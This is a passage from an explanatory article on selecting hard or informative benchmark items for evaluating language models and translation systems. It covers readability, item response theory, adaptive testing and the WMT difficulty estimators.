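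The mathematics set is the only one of the three with difficulty measured from students' answers, and it has the lowest correlations. In that set, the readability formulas explained about 5% of the variance in difficulty, and BERT explained about 18%.

### Training a predictor on language models' answers

Here, a benchmark question's difficulty means how often models fail it. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor to estimate this from the question's text. Their study covers 22 benchmarks and, in the version presented at ICML, 183 models. An earlier version, with 172 models and 217,268 questions, gives the details.

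For each question, the researchers put a short description of the benchmark in front of the text. The description gives the benchmark's name, its year and what it tests. They then used the language model Llama 3 8B to turn the combined text into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted difficulty = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆e₄₀₉₆ + b

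Here e₁ to e₄₀₉₆ are the numbers in the embedding, and the weights w and the constant b are the same for all questions. The output is one number on the difficulty scale of the simple item response theory curve.

The researchers train the predictor on the models' right and wrong answers. They adjust its weights to maximize the probability that the curve, using the predicted difficulties, assigns to those answers. The predictor can then estimate the difficulty of a question that no model has answered. It still depends on many answers to older questions, since the researchers kept only questions that at least 30 models had attempted, and its estimates describe what was hard for those models.

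Truong and colleagues tested the predictor on unseen questions by comparing it with the usual method, which estimates each question's difficulty directly from models' answers. One measure was the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The usual method averaged 0.83 on answers held back from training. The plots for the 22 benchmarks show similar values for the text-based predictor on the training and test questions. Replacing Llama with another embedding model made little difference.

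This is stronger evidence than any of the readability tests, but it doesn't show how well the predictor orders individual questions. Another measure is the correlation between a model's estimated ability and its average score on the full benchmark. This correlation could be almost perfect even if the predictor gave every question the same difficulty, because estimated ability would then depend only on the number of correct answers. The AUC depends more on question difficulty, but on a benchmark with many subjects, such as MMLU, a predictor can raise it by recognising the hard subjects. A rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty within each subject would be a more direct test for difficulty-based sampling.

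The team also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. On average, the difficulty of new questions was within 0.15 units of the target, as measured by the researchers' own predictor. This result isn't evidence that the questions were as hard for models as intended.

### Asking a language model how hard a question is

A language model can also rate a question's difficulty without any special training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested more than 20 models on four exams with difficulty data from real students. They gave each model a question and its correct answer and asked it to estimate the difficulty. The rank correlation between estimated difficulty and actual difficulty for students averaged only 0.28 across all models and exams. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34.

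The team also had the models take the exams and used their right and wrong answers to estimate a second difficulty for each question. The table compares both with the difficulty for students.

| Exam | Models' ratings, average | Models' ratings, best model | Difficulty from models' own answers | Questions that 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 75.6% |
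| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 35.6% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 45.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 54.6% |

The models tended to rate questions as easier than they were for students, and the stronger models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results. Telling a model to imagine a weak student didn't reliably improve its ratings. Averaging its ratings over several imagined students raised the overall correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, which the team attributes to random errors cancelling out.

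The ratings were even less useful for predicting the models' own mistakes. The average AUC was 0.56, and GPT-5 had the highest at 0.67. Li and colleagues call this a lack of introspection, but the test doesn't fully support that, because the models had seen the correct answer and were asked to rate difficulty for students, not to predict their own failures.

Models' ratings of their own effort help predict whether they answer correctly, but they add little to outside ratings of a question's difficulty. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), 12 models rated their own effort, ability and confidence, among other things. On the standard set of tasks, the effort rating explained an extra 9.7% of the variance in correctness after the researchers controlled for prompt length, but less than 1% after they controlled for external difficulty ratings instead. Because the set mixes several tasks, the effort ratings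 may again partly reflect which tasks are hard.

### Difficulty for students and difficulty for models

The third column of correlations in the table from Li and colleagues shows a limit of any method that relies on human difficulty. Even a perfect prediction of how students do on a question would be a weak guide to whether models fail it. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions that were in the hardest third for students.

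Difficulty level can correlate only weakly with failure even when a model does clearly worse on the hardest questions than on the easiest. *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures of ChatGPT*, a 2026 study of 316 questions from a German medical exam, used five difficulty levels based on data from users of a study platform. GPT-5 Instant answered 98.9% of the easiest questions correctly and 78.1% of the hardest. If the levels had equal numbers of questions and accuracy fell in a straight line, the correlation between level and failure would be only about 0.23, because the model still answered most of the hardest questions correctly.

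The same problem affects a subset chosen by difficulty predicted from the questions' text. Suppose an evaluator keeps the tenth of a benchmark with the highest predicted difficulty, and that predicted and actual difficulty both follow normal distributions. With random selection, 10% of the chosen questions would be among the hardest tenth. That share would rise to about 18% with a correlation of 0.23, as for the readability formulas on mathematics questions, and to about 29% with BERT's correlation of 0.44.

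Text alone has predicted a modest part of the difficulty that students experience in mathematics, and apparently more in reading comprehension, where the difficulty labels are less trustworthy. Readability has helped slightly in predicting which elementary word problems models fail, but it has not helped with the CFA questions. The predictor from Truong and colleagues is the most promising of these methods for a new benchmark, but an evaluator should first run a few models on a sample of the benchmark's questions and check whether they fail the ones the predictor rates as hard.

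## Choosing questions by how earlier models answered them

If other models have already taken a benchmark, an evaluator can estimate each question's difficulty from their results instead of guessing it from the text. The simplest estimate is the share of those models that got the question wrong. This requires only a record of which questions each model got right, which some public leaderboards provide.

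The table below shows how five imaginary models answered six items, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Model A is the strongest and model E the weakest.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
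| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

On all six items, A and B score 4, C scores 3, and D and E score 2. If an evaluator keeps only the three most-failed items (4, 5 and 6), models A to E score 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the weakest model, E, ties with the strongest. On items 2, 3 and 4, they score 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the widest possible spread on three items and puts the models in the right order.

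Item 6 doesn't help tell these models apart because every model fails it. Item 5 makes the ranking less accurate because only the weakest model passes it, perhaps through a lucky guess or a wrong answer key. Its failure share would be 80% whichever model had passed. No choice of items can separate A from B because they gave the same answer to every item.

The share of models that fail a question is also a rough estimate when few models have answered it. If the models are drawn at random from a larger population, the standard error for a question that half of them fail is 14 percentage points with 12 models and 7 points with 50. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because related models tend to fail the same questions.

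### Discrimination, difficulty and information

Item response theory can estimate an item's discrimination along with its difficulty. The two-parameter curve gives the chance p that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. With a = 1, this is the one-parameter curve that explains why scores bunch together. If one model's ability is one unit above b and another's is one unit below, their chances of passing are 62% and 38% when a is 0.5, 73% and 27% when a is 1, and 88% and 12% when a is 2.

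To fit the curve, a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed table of answers most probable. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* with the answers of 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted each of six benchmarks separately because a single fit across all six gave worse results. Fits that allowed for several kinds of ability also gave worse results. Once the program has estimated every item's discrimination and difficulty, an evaluator can hold those values constant and estimate a new model's ability from its answers to any subset of the items.

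If two models answer the same items, each model's estimated ability depends only on the sum of the discriminations (a) of the items it gets right. A correct answer to a hard item therefore counts no more than a correct answer to an easy item with the same discrimination, but difficulty does matter when choosing which items to ask.

An item is useful for measuring a model's ability if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of a correct answer. The slope of the curve is a × p(1 − p), and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p). The item's information is the square of the slope divided by that variance:

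information = a² × p(1 − p)

An item's information is highest at p = 50%, where ability equals difficulty. The standard error of an ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all items. The table shows how many items with a = 1 a test would need for a standard error of 0.2.

| Model's chance of passing each item | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
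| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 2,525 |

Among items that discriminate equally well, the best for comparing top models are therefore those that top models pass about half the time. An item they pass 5% of the time is as uninformative as one they pass 95% of the time. In the imaginary 1,000-item benchmark from the earlier sections, the 100 hard items provide 70% of the information about a model of ability 3, the 200 medium items provide 25%, and the 700 easy items provide 5%.

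Guessing raises the pass rate at which an item gives the most information. With the version of the formula in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, which allows for guessing, that pass rate is about 81% for a two-option item. Even at that rate, the item gives only a little over a third as much information as an item that models can't guess. Each answer to a WinoGrande item therefore gave little information, even though the average item suited the models in the 2024 experiment.

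High discrimination can partly make up for a less suitable difficulty. An item with a = 2 that a model passes 90% of the time has an information value of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for an item with a = 1 that it passes half the time. But a steeper curve flattens sooner, so for a model two units above an item's difficulty, the information is 0.10 if a is 1 and only 0.02 if a is 3. Items that sharply separate weak models from strong ones can therefore be nearly useless for comparing strong models.

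### Keeping the items that most models failed

*ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) selected questions only by the share of models that got them wrong. Schmidt used several language models to write and check 200 multiple-choice questions on actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions, then kept the 100 on which the tested models had the lowest average accuracy. The results cover 50 models from eight providers.

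Average accuracy on the kept questions ranged from 7.8% to 94.1%, so every discarded question must have averaged about 94% or more. This step therefore mostly removed questions that nearly all models could answer. That reduces testing costs without losing much information, but it didn't separate the top models. Four tied at 98% and another scored 97%.

The failure shares came from a group that included small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, and an item that many small models fail can still be easy for a top model. Ranking the items by the top models' failures alone wouldn't have helped much, because each of the four failed two of the 100 items, so at most eight items could distinguish between any of them.

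Top scores were lower on Schmidt's second test, which had 100 open-ended questions and used a language model to compare each final answer with the key. The best score was 87%, and several leading models scored 10 to 15 points lower than on the multiple-choice test. Schmidt attributes this to models being able to eliminate wrong choices when they are given answer options. But all the open-ended questions were calculations, compared with 46 of the 100 multiple-choice questions, so the subject matter may also have contributed.

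Choosing items that people expect to be hard can have even less effect. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the wrong steps in medical reasoning. Its hard subset contains 700 examples in which the error had not changed the final answer and had a low severity score. The score depends on how much of the reasoning the error disrupts, how important the affected step is for safety, and the type of error.

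Leading models scored only 1.5 points lower on average on these subtle errors than on the full test, and one of the nine models didn't score lower at all. GPT-5.4, which had the highest score on the full test, lost 2.6 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest, lost 3.5, so the gap between them grew from 11.8 to 12.7 points. With about a ninth as many examples, chance error would be about three times as large, so the subset probably separates these two models less reliably than the full test.

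### Finding the model size at which an item becomes solvable

Instead of counting failures, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *STEM*, look at which models fail. They use eight models from the Qwen3 family, which range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and assume that a larger model should be able to do whatever a smaller one can. The method has four steps:

1. All eight models answer every item, and the researchers list the results from the smallest model to the largest.
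2. They keep an item only if the results change from wrong to right at most once and never change back. In the pattern 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, the fourth model is the first to succeed.
3. They label the item with the position of that model, from 1 to 8, or with 9 if every model fails.
4. They draw equally many items from each label and give them to a new model. The label at which its accuracy first drops sharply indicates its place in the family.

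An item with a perfectly regular pattern is an extreme case of the two-parameter curve, in which discrimination is so high that the chance of success jumps from 0% to 100%. Many real items don't fit this pattern. The researchers discarded 66% of the items in GPQA, 53% in SuperGPQA, 48% in MMLU-Pro, 42% in MATH, 38% in MMLU and 13% in GSM8K.

Hu and colleagues interpret irregular patterns as a sign of leakage, reasoning that a small model that passes where a larger one fails has probably memorised the answer. Guessing is a simpler explanation for many of them. If eight models guess at random on a question with four options, the pattern will be regular only about 15% of the time. On GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, the eight models' official scores ranged from 27% to 49%, so the models must have guessed often. GSM8K, whose answers are numbers and therefore hard to guess, had the fewest irregular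 items.

Larger models in the family aren't always better, either. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.4% on GPQA, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 39.9%. When two models have similar ability, either one may solve an item that the other fails. Discarding every such item removes some that help compare models of about that ability.

The team tested STEM by placing two models from other families, Llama 3 8B and GLM-4 9B, within the Qwen3 range. In 100 trials of 100 questions each, STEM always placed both models correctly. Random sampling always placed Llama 3 correctly, but it placed GLM-4 correctly in 88% of trials.

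But Llama 3 8B's reference score was 53.90, only 0.11 points below the next Qwen3 model's 54.01, so the two were almost tied in the reference ranking. Both test models were also far below the top of the family, so the result doesn't show whether the method can rank leading models. Ranking those would require mostly items with labels 8 and 9, and label 8 depends on a single success by the largest model. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that few model families come in enough sizes, and that the labels need expensive updates as models improve.

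### Selecting the most informative items

*Lost in Benchmarks?* selects items by information, using a curve with two additional parameters:

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing rate c is the chance that a very weak model answers correctly, and the feasibility d is the highest chance a very strong model can reach. One neural network estimates each model's ability, and another estimates the four values for each item. The researchers trained both networks together on the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The networks predicted 80.0% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 71% to 72% for traditional ways of fitting the same curve.

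The team then compared several ways of choosing 400 items. The table shows the standard deviation of the models' scores, in percentage points, and their agreement with the outside ranking based on people's votes. Agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The strong group leaves out the weaker models.

| Items | Spread, mixed group | Agreement, mixed group | Spread, strong group | Agreement, strong group |
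|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 20.8 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 0.24 |
| Random 400 | 20.5 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 0.24 |
| 400 by clustering | 17.5 | 0.60 | 7.6 | 0.14 |
| 400 with highest discrimination | 42.9 | 0.56 | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| 400 with highest information | 7.0 | 0.69 | 5.7 | 0.71 |

In the mixed group, the items with the highest discrimination gave the widest spread and the worst ranking, while the most informative items gave the narrowest spread and the best ranking. Among strong models, the high-discrimination items produced no spread, because they distinguish broad levels of ability and the strong models were all at the same level. Clustering, which groups items by which models pass them, gave the strong models the widest spread and the worst ranking. An evaluator who chose the method with the widest spread would therefore have picked the worst ranking in both groups.

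With the 1,000 most informative items, agreement among the strong models rose to 0.90. That is a large improvement, but it was measured on only seven models, or 21 pairs. The full set ordered 8 of those pairs differently from the reference, while the 1,000 items ordered only 1 differently. The researchers also estimated the item values using answers from a group that included these seven models, and 12 answers per item are very few for estimating four numbers.

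The study also found that the hardest items in these benchmarks rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities above 3.0. On the two-parameter curve with a = 1, a model two units above an item's difficulty passes it 88% of the time, and the item gives less than half its maximum information. Even the best subset of these benchmarks therefore contains few items hard enough to measure the best models well.

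Most of these methods record only whether an answer was right. In MetaEval, Wang and colleagues also use which wrong option each model chose. This helps because an item with one tempting wrong answer can be missed by the same share of models as an item on which they guess at random. Their statistical model assumes that a language model either knows an item or doesn't, and that each answer option has its own appeal. An item's discrimination is how much more plausible the correct option becomes when the model knows the item. They aimed to estimate full benchmark scores from few items, and in the best case they used 2.5% of MMLU-Pro with an average error of 1.2%.

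### Results with only 18 models

Estimating several values per item requires many models, and there may not be enough for newer kinds of AI. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, compared ten selection methods on audio models, which answer spoken input. They had results for 18 models on about 16,000 items from 40 tasks. In each trial, they chose items using 12 of the models and checked how well the other 6 models' scores on those items correlated with their scores on the full set. The table gives the average correlations for five of the methods.

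| Method | 10 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced by task | 0.559 | 0.784 | 0.856 | 0.916 | 0.959 |
| Highest variance between models | 0.525 | 0.676 | 0.716 | 0.756 | 0.804 |
| Equal numbers from ten difficulty levels | 0.608 | 0.811 | 0.863 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Item response theory | 0.486 | 0.778 | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.960 |
| Anchor points | 0.797 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.940 | 0.952 |

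The method based on item response theory estimated six numbers per item, five for discrimination on different abilities and one for difficulty. It did worse than random selection with 10 to 30 items and about equally well with more. Gan and colleagues suggest that it overfitted the 12 models. Spreading the items over ten levels of average score did slightly better at most subset sizes. The anchor-points method, which groups items by the models' scores and keeps one item per group, did far better than either for small subsets.

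Choosing the items with the highest variance between models performed worst overall of the ten methods. For right-or-wrong items, these are the items that half the models pass. The method may have done poorly partly because it ignored which models passed each item, and partly because it ignored which task the item came from, although every task counted equally in the full score. The study measured agreement with full scores rather than separation between strong models, so it tests the reliability of the item estimates more than difficulty-based sampling itself.

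### Choosing the next item from the answers so far

The most informative items for a weak model are different from those for a strong one, so no fixed subset is best for both. Schools and testing companies address this with computerized adaptive testing, in which each answer affects the choice of the next question. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models under the name Fluid Benchmarking. The procedure is as follows:

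1. Estimate a and b for every item from earlier models' answers.
2. Give the new model a first item, which is the same for every model.
3. Estimate the model's ability from all its answers so far.
4. Choose the unused item with the highest information at that ability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model has answered a set number of items or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose that every item has a = 1, the benchmark has items of every difficulty, and earlier models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first item has difficulty 0. If the model answers correctly, its estimated ability rises from 0 to 0.40, and the next item has difficulty 0.40. A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.74, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.07.

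In such a test, strong models get harder items than weak ones, and all of them pass roughly half. The evaluator therefore has to compare the models by their ability estimates instead of their accuracy. The method still measures the models more precisely.

The researchers tested Fluid Benchmarking on six models at 61 to 94 checkpoints during training. The table compares three methods, each using 100 items. Rank distance measures how far apart the rankings were on two benchmarks of the same skill, so lower is better. Variation measures how much the result changed from one checkpoint to the next, relative to the overall improvement. The last column is the rank correlation between the result and the amount of training.

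| Method | Rank distance | Variation | Correlation with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive items, ability estimate | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |

Replacing accuracy with an ability estimate accounted for most of the improvement in rank distance, and choosing items adaptively accounted for most of the drop in variation. With 500 items, adaptive choice barely changed rank distance (8.3 compared with 8.4) but still more than halved the variation.

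Fixed subsets of hard questions did worse than adaptively chosen questions. MAGI, a subset of 1,848 difficult MMLU questions, had a rank distance of 14.5, compared with 8.3 for the same number of adaptively chosen questions, and a variation of 20.4, compared with 4.8. It was probably too hard for many of the models tested, most of which had about 7 billion parameters and were still in training. On a hard subset of 460 ARC Challenge questions, the difference in rank distance was smaller, at 15.9 compared with 14.0.

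Adaptive testing also detected progress on a nearly saturated test. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while the ability estimate from 500 adaptive items kept rising. In another experiment, reaching a set level of precision took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway, so a fixed number would have been too large at some stages or too small at others.

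These are strong results for tracking a model during training, when its ability changes a lot. They don't show that the method can distinguish finished models with nearly equal abilities. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety benchmarks.

Ling and colleagues point out two practical drawbacks. Testing takes longer than running all the items at once, because the evaluator has to wait for each answer or batch of answers before choosing more items. Models also answer different items, which makes direct comparison and replication harder. In particular, the evaluator can't compare two models item by item to reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores.

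### Weighting items instead of dropping them

An evaluator can also keep every item and give more weight to the useful ones. *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks* (Etzine, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a metric called EMDM. A baseline model (Mistral 7B in most of the experiments) answers every item twice and explains its reasoning. The first prompt includes a few worked examples, and the examples in the second include the item itself and its correct answer. GPT-4 judges whether the reasoning is sound.

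Each attempt has four possible outcomes, because the answer and the reasoning can each be right or wrong. The two attempts give 16 categories of items. A program assigns each category a weight between 0.1 and 2.0, with higher weights for categories in which other models' answers differ more. A model's EMDM score is its weighted average.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral 7B got both the answer and the reasoning right on both attempts for 559 of 1,166 items, which received the minimum weight of 0.1. The maximum weight went to 46 items that the model got completely wrong even after it had seen the answer, and to 113 items for which it gave the right answer only with help and still reasoned badly.

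These 159 items make up 14% of the benchmark but have 72% of the total weight, so the method is close to selecting a subset. Because the weights are so unequal, the 1,166 items give about as much precision as 290 equally weighted ones.

Etzine and colleagues report that weighting the questions widened the range of scores on ARC-Challenge from 17% to 46.8% of the best model's score. In percentage points, the gap between Mistral 7B and GPT-4o grew from about 16 to 40. The standard error of the gap grew by a slightly larger factor, from roughly 1.4 to 3.6 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The gap was therefore about 12 standard errors with ordinary accuracy and 11 with the weights. The weighting also guaranteed part of the increase, since the highest weights went to items that Mistral 7B had failed.

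The weighting did little to separate the strongest models. Three versions of GPT-4 had weighted scores of 83%, 85% and 86%, and chance error could produce gaps that small. On MMLU the weights made almost no difference, because the models' accuracy followed a similar pattern across the categories. The judgments of reasoning quality also contributed little to the range. Using only right and wrong answers from the two attempts still gave a range of 41 points on ARC-Challenge. Etzine and colleagues suggest this as a cheaper alternative, though a less consistent one across benchmarks.

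The weights can also reverse the ranking of two models. Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, scored 71% on ARC-Challenge and Mistral 7B scored 79%. With weights based on Mistral 7B, their scores were 51% and 50%, so the weaker model ranked higher. It had failed many items that were easy for the other models, but those items now had little weight. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen2-1.5B's score was higher than it deserved, and they recommend using the weakest model in the comparison as the baseline, if it isn't too weak. The formula for the weights doesn't take into account which model is right, and neither does a count of the pairs of models that an item divides.

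### Items that no earlier model solved

Selection based on earlier answers is least useful for the items that no earlier model solved, which may matter most for a new leading model. These items all have a failure share of 100%, and STEM gives them the label 9. Fluid Benchmarking gives them all practically the same maximum difficulty. Yet some may be just beyond the earlier models, while others may be far beyond them or have a wrong answer key.

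When every model fails a question, the strength of that evidence also depends on how many models were tested. If all 12 models fail, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar models that could still pass is about 22%. If all 102 models fail, the limit is about 3%. Both figures assume that the models fail independently, which related models don't.

In an adaptive test, a model that is better than all the earlier ones will quickly reach the items that none of them solved. Hofmann and colleagues note that the procedure can't rank these items by difficulty, and they recommend regularly updating the item estimates with results from newer models. A predictor that uses the question's text, such as the one by Truong and colleagues, could assign different difficulties to unsolved items, but the evaluator couldn't check those predictions until some model had solved a few of the items.

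## Selecting hard texts for machine translation tests

Machine translation researchers already choose part of a major public test by predicted difficulty. The test is used in a yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The organisers collect new texts, have dozens of systems translate them and pay people to rate the translations.

A text can have many good translations, so these ratings take the place of an answer key. In the usual scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), a rater marks each error as minor or major and then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. For some language pairs, raters use a more detailed scheme, MQM, in which they also name the type of each error. A formula then adds up the penalties, so a perfect translation scores 0 and all others score below 0.

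By 2024 the test had become too easy for the best systems. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, found that the top system in each language almost always scored between 90 and 100. For English to Spanish, the top systems made hardly any errors. Weaker systems still had room to improve, since the average score across all systems was 84.4 and 20.7% of the translations had a perfect score.

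### Difficulty as expected translation quality

Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty for one system and one target language as the score people give that system's translation. If a system scores 60 on one text and 90 on another, the first is harder for it. An estimator has to predict these scores without seeing the translations.

To test an estimator, the team takes one system and one language and compares the predicted order of the texts with their order by human score. The measure of agreement is again Kendall's τ, this time over pairs of texts and with an adjustment for ties. The team averages τ over the systems for each language and then over the languages:

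DEC = (1/L) Σ_l (1/M_l) Σ_m τ(predicted scores, human scores of system m in language l)

DEC stands for difficulty estimation correlation, L is the number of languages and M_l is the number of systems for language l. Each τ covers only one system, so an estimator can't raise its DEC by telling good systems from bad ones. The table shows the results on the 2024 test with ESA ratings.

| Estimator | Information used | DEC |
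|---|---|---|
| Word rarity | how uncommon the words are | −0.040 |
| GPT-4o as judge | the text, with or without the target language | 0.077 to 0.080 |
| Syntactic complexity | depth of the grammatical tree | 0.080 |
| Command A as judge | the text, with or without the target language | 0.072 to 0.104 |
| Text length | number of tokens | 0.121 |
| PreCOMET | the text; trained to predict its usefulness in a test | 0.142 to 0.153 |
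| Artificial crowd | automatic quality scores for four other models' translations | 0.166 to 0.177 |
| Sentinel-src-24 | the text; trained on ratings of earlier translations | 0.182 |
| Best possible, text only | average human score of each text | 0.224 |
| Best possible, text and language | average human score of each text in each language | 0.301 |

Sentinel-src-24 is a version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, with an added network that outputs a single number. The researchers trained it on source texts from earlier WMT contests and other rated data, paired with people's scores for the translations. The translations themselves are not part of its input, so it can only learn which kinds of text tend to be translated badly. Its DEC of 0.182 means that, ignoring ties, it orders about 59% of text pairs correctly. Ranking by text length gets 56% right, and guessing gets 50%.

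The two general language models did worse than a count of the text's length. The prompt may partly explain this, because it asked how proficient a person would have to be to translate the text, on a scale from beginner to mastery, and people and machines have trouble with somewhat different texts. The correlation between a human translator's scores and a system's was between 0.109 and 0.137, compared with 0.151 to 0.221 for pairs of systems.

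A text's estimated translation difficulty can be very different from its readability. The estimator rated "City get a nice easy draw at home" among the hardest texts, though its Flesch score of 93 means it is very easy to read. A translator has to work out that City is probably a football club and what "draw" means here. The estimator rated the headline "Developing the next generation of hybrid vehicles in Europe" among the easiest, though its Flesch score of 19 means it is very hard to read. These estimates came from a later version, Sentinel-src-25, whose training data included the 2024 ratings, so they illustrate its behaviour but don't test it.

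### Why the best possible value is low

The limit of 0.224 applies to estimators that give each text one number for all systems and languages. The researchers found it by using each text's average human rating as the estimate. Even this average predicts a single system's scores poorly, because systems fail on different texts. If one system mistranslates an idiom in text A and another confuses two names in text B, no single order of A and B is right for both. The target language also matters, so using a separate average for each language raises the limit to 0.301.

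Uncertain ratings probably lower the limit too. Most scores are between 90 and 100, where a difference of a few points can depend on who rated the translation. With MQM ratings, which covered three language pairs, the text-only limit was 0.404. Sentinel-src-24 reached 0.246 and text length 0.222, so length was nearly as good as the trained model. This may be because MQM adds up penalties, and a longer text leaves more room for errors.

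Under ESA, Sentinel-src-24 gets about four fifths of the way to the text-only limit. But that limit concerns texts that are hard for systems in general, and better systems don't necessarily beat worse ones on those texts.

### The hardest quarter of the 2024 test

The team then used the estimators to choose the hardest 25% of the 2024 texts. They took the scores on each subset from the existing human ratings.

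| Selection | Perfect translations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full test | 20.7% | 84.4 |
| Random quarter | 21.0% | 84.4 |
| Command A as judge | 16.1% | 83.0 |
| Text length | 14.1% | 82.7 |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 12.1% | 79.1 |
| Artificial crowd | 13.3% | 78.3 |
| Best possible, text only | 13.3% | 74.9 |
| Best possible, text and language | 11.4% | 71.6 |

Sentinel-src-24 lowered the average by 5.3 points, a little over half of the 9.5 points possible when the same texts are used for all languages. The artificial crowd lowered it slightly more, but it requires translating every text with several large models. It would also bias the test against those models if they were later evaluated on it.

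Part of the fall in the average score may come from selecting more speech transcripts, which had the lowest scores of the four main kinds of text. Using Sentinel-src-24 to select the hardest quarter of each kind lowered the average score by 2.4 points for news, 2.8 for speech, 4.5 for social media and 6.0 for literature. Picking the longest texts worked slightly better than Sentinel-src-24 for literature, but in speech the longest texts had higher scores than a random selection.

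Sentinel-src-24 also favours long texts more than their difficulty warrants. Its predicted difficulty correlated with length at 0.66, while difficulty according to the human ratings correlated with length at 0.22. The researchers found no sign that it favoured texts full of errors.

They conclude that it selects texts for which systems produce more varied translations. That would be useful, because identical translations can't separate systems, but the evidence is weak. Predicted difficulty had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.09 with two measures of how much the translations differed, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for actual difficulty. Predicted difficulty correlated more strongly, at 0.36, with the share of translations that no other system had produced word for word. But text length correlated even more strongly with that share, at 0.52, since two systems rarely translate a long passage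 identically.

The experiment shows that the chosen texts were harder, but not that they ranked the systems better. Proietti and colleagues judged the subsets by the average score and the share of perfect translations, and did not measure how well the subsets separated the systems or preserved their ranking. They did check for bias towards particular systems, and found that the estimator's predictions matched the scores of ONLINE-B, an anonymised commercial service, more closely than average, and those of Gemini 1.5 Pro less closely. A test built with the estimator might therefore be harder for ONLINE-B and easier for Gemini, although the difference could be due to chance.

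Keeping a quarter of the texts doubles the standard error of the gap between two systems, if the gap varies as much from text to text as before. Translations of the Sentinel quarter fell an average of 20.9 points short of a perfect score, compared with 15.6 on the full test, or about a third more. If every system's shortfall grew by a third, the gaps between systems would too. Separation, the gap divided by its standard error, would then be roughly 67% of its value on the full test, compared with 50% for a random quarter. But if the variation from text to text also grew by a third, the hard quarter would have no advantage over a random one.

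### Difficulty and disagreement between systems

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan tested rankings in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025), published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. When there isn't enough money for people to rate every text, they wanted to find a subset that ranks the systems as the full set does. This aim differs from spreading out the scores, but their results are still informative because they compare difficulty with other reasons for choosing a text, such as differences in quality between the systems' translations.

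The researchers used nine language pairs from the 2023 contest and chose between 5% and 50% of the texts in each. They used an automatic metric in place of human ratings during selection, then checked the rankings against the human ratings. For each criterion, they tried one version that used the systems' translations and another that used a model trained to predict a text's usefulness from the text alone. The table shows the agreement with the full ranking, in percent, when each kind of text had an equal share of the subset. The measure, soft pairwise accuracy, also accounts for how statistically certain the order of each pair of systems is.

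| Criterion | Using translations | Using the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Low average quality (difficulty) | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| Difficulty multiplied by discrimination | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Differences in quality between systems | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Differences between the translations themselves | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| Same order of systems as on the full set | 93.2 | 93.0 |

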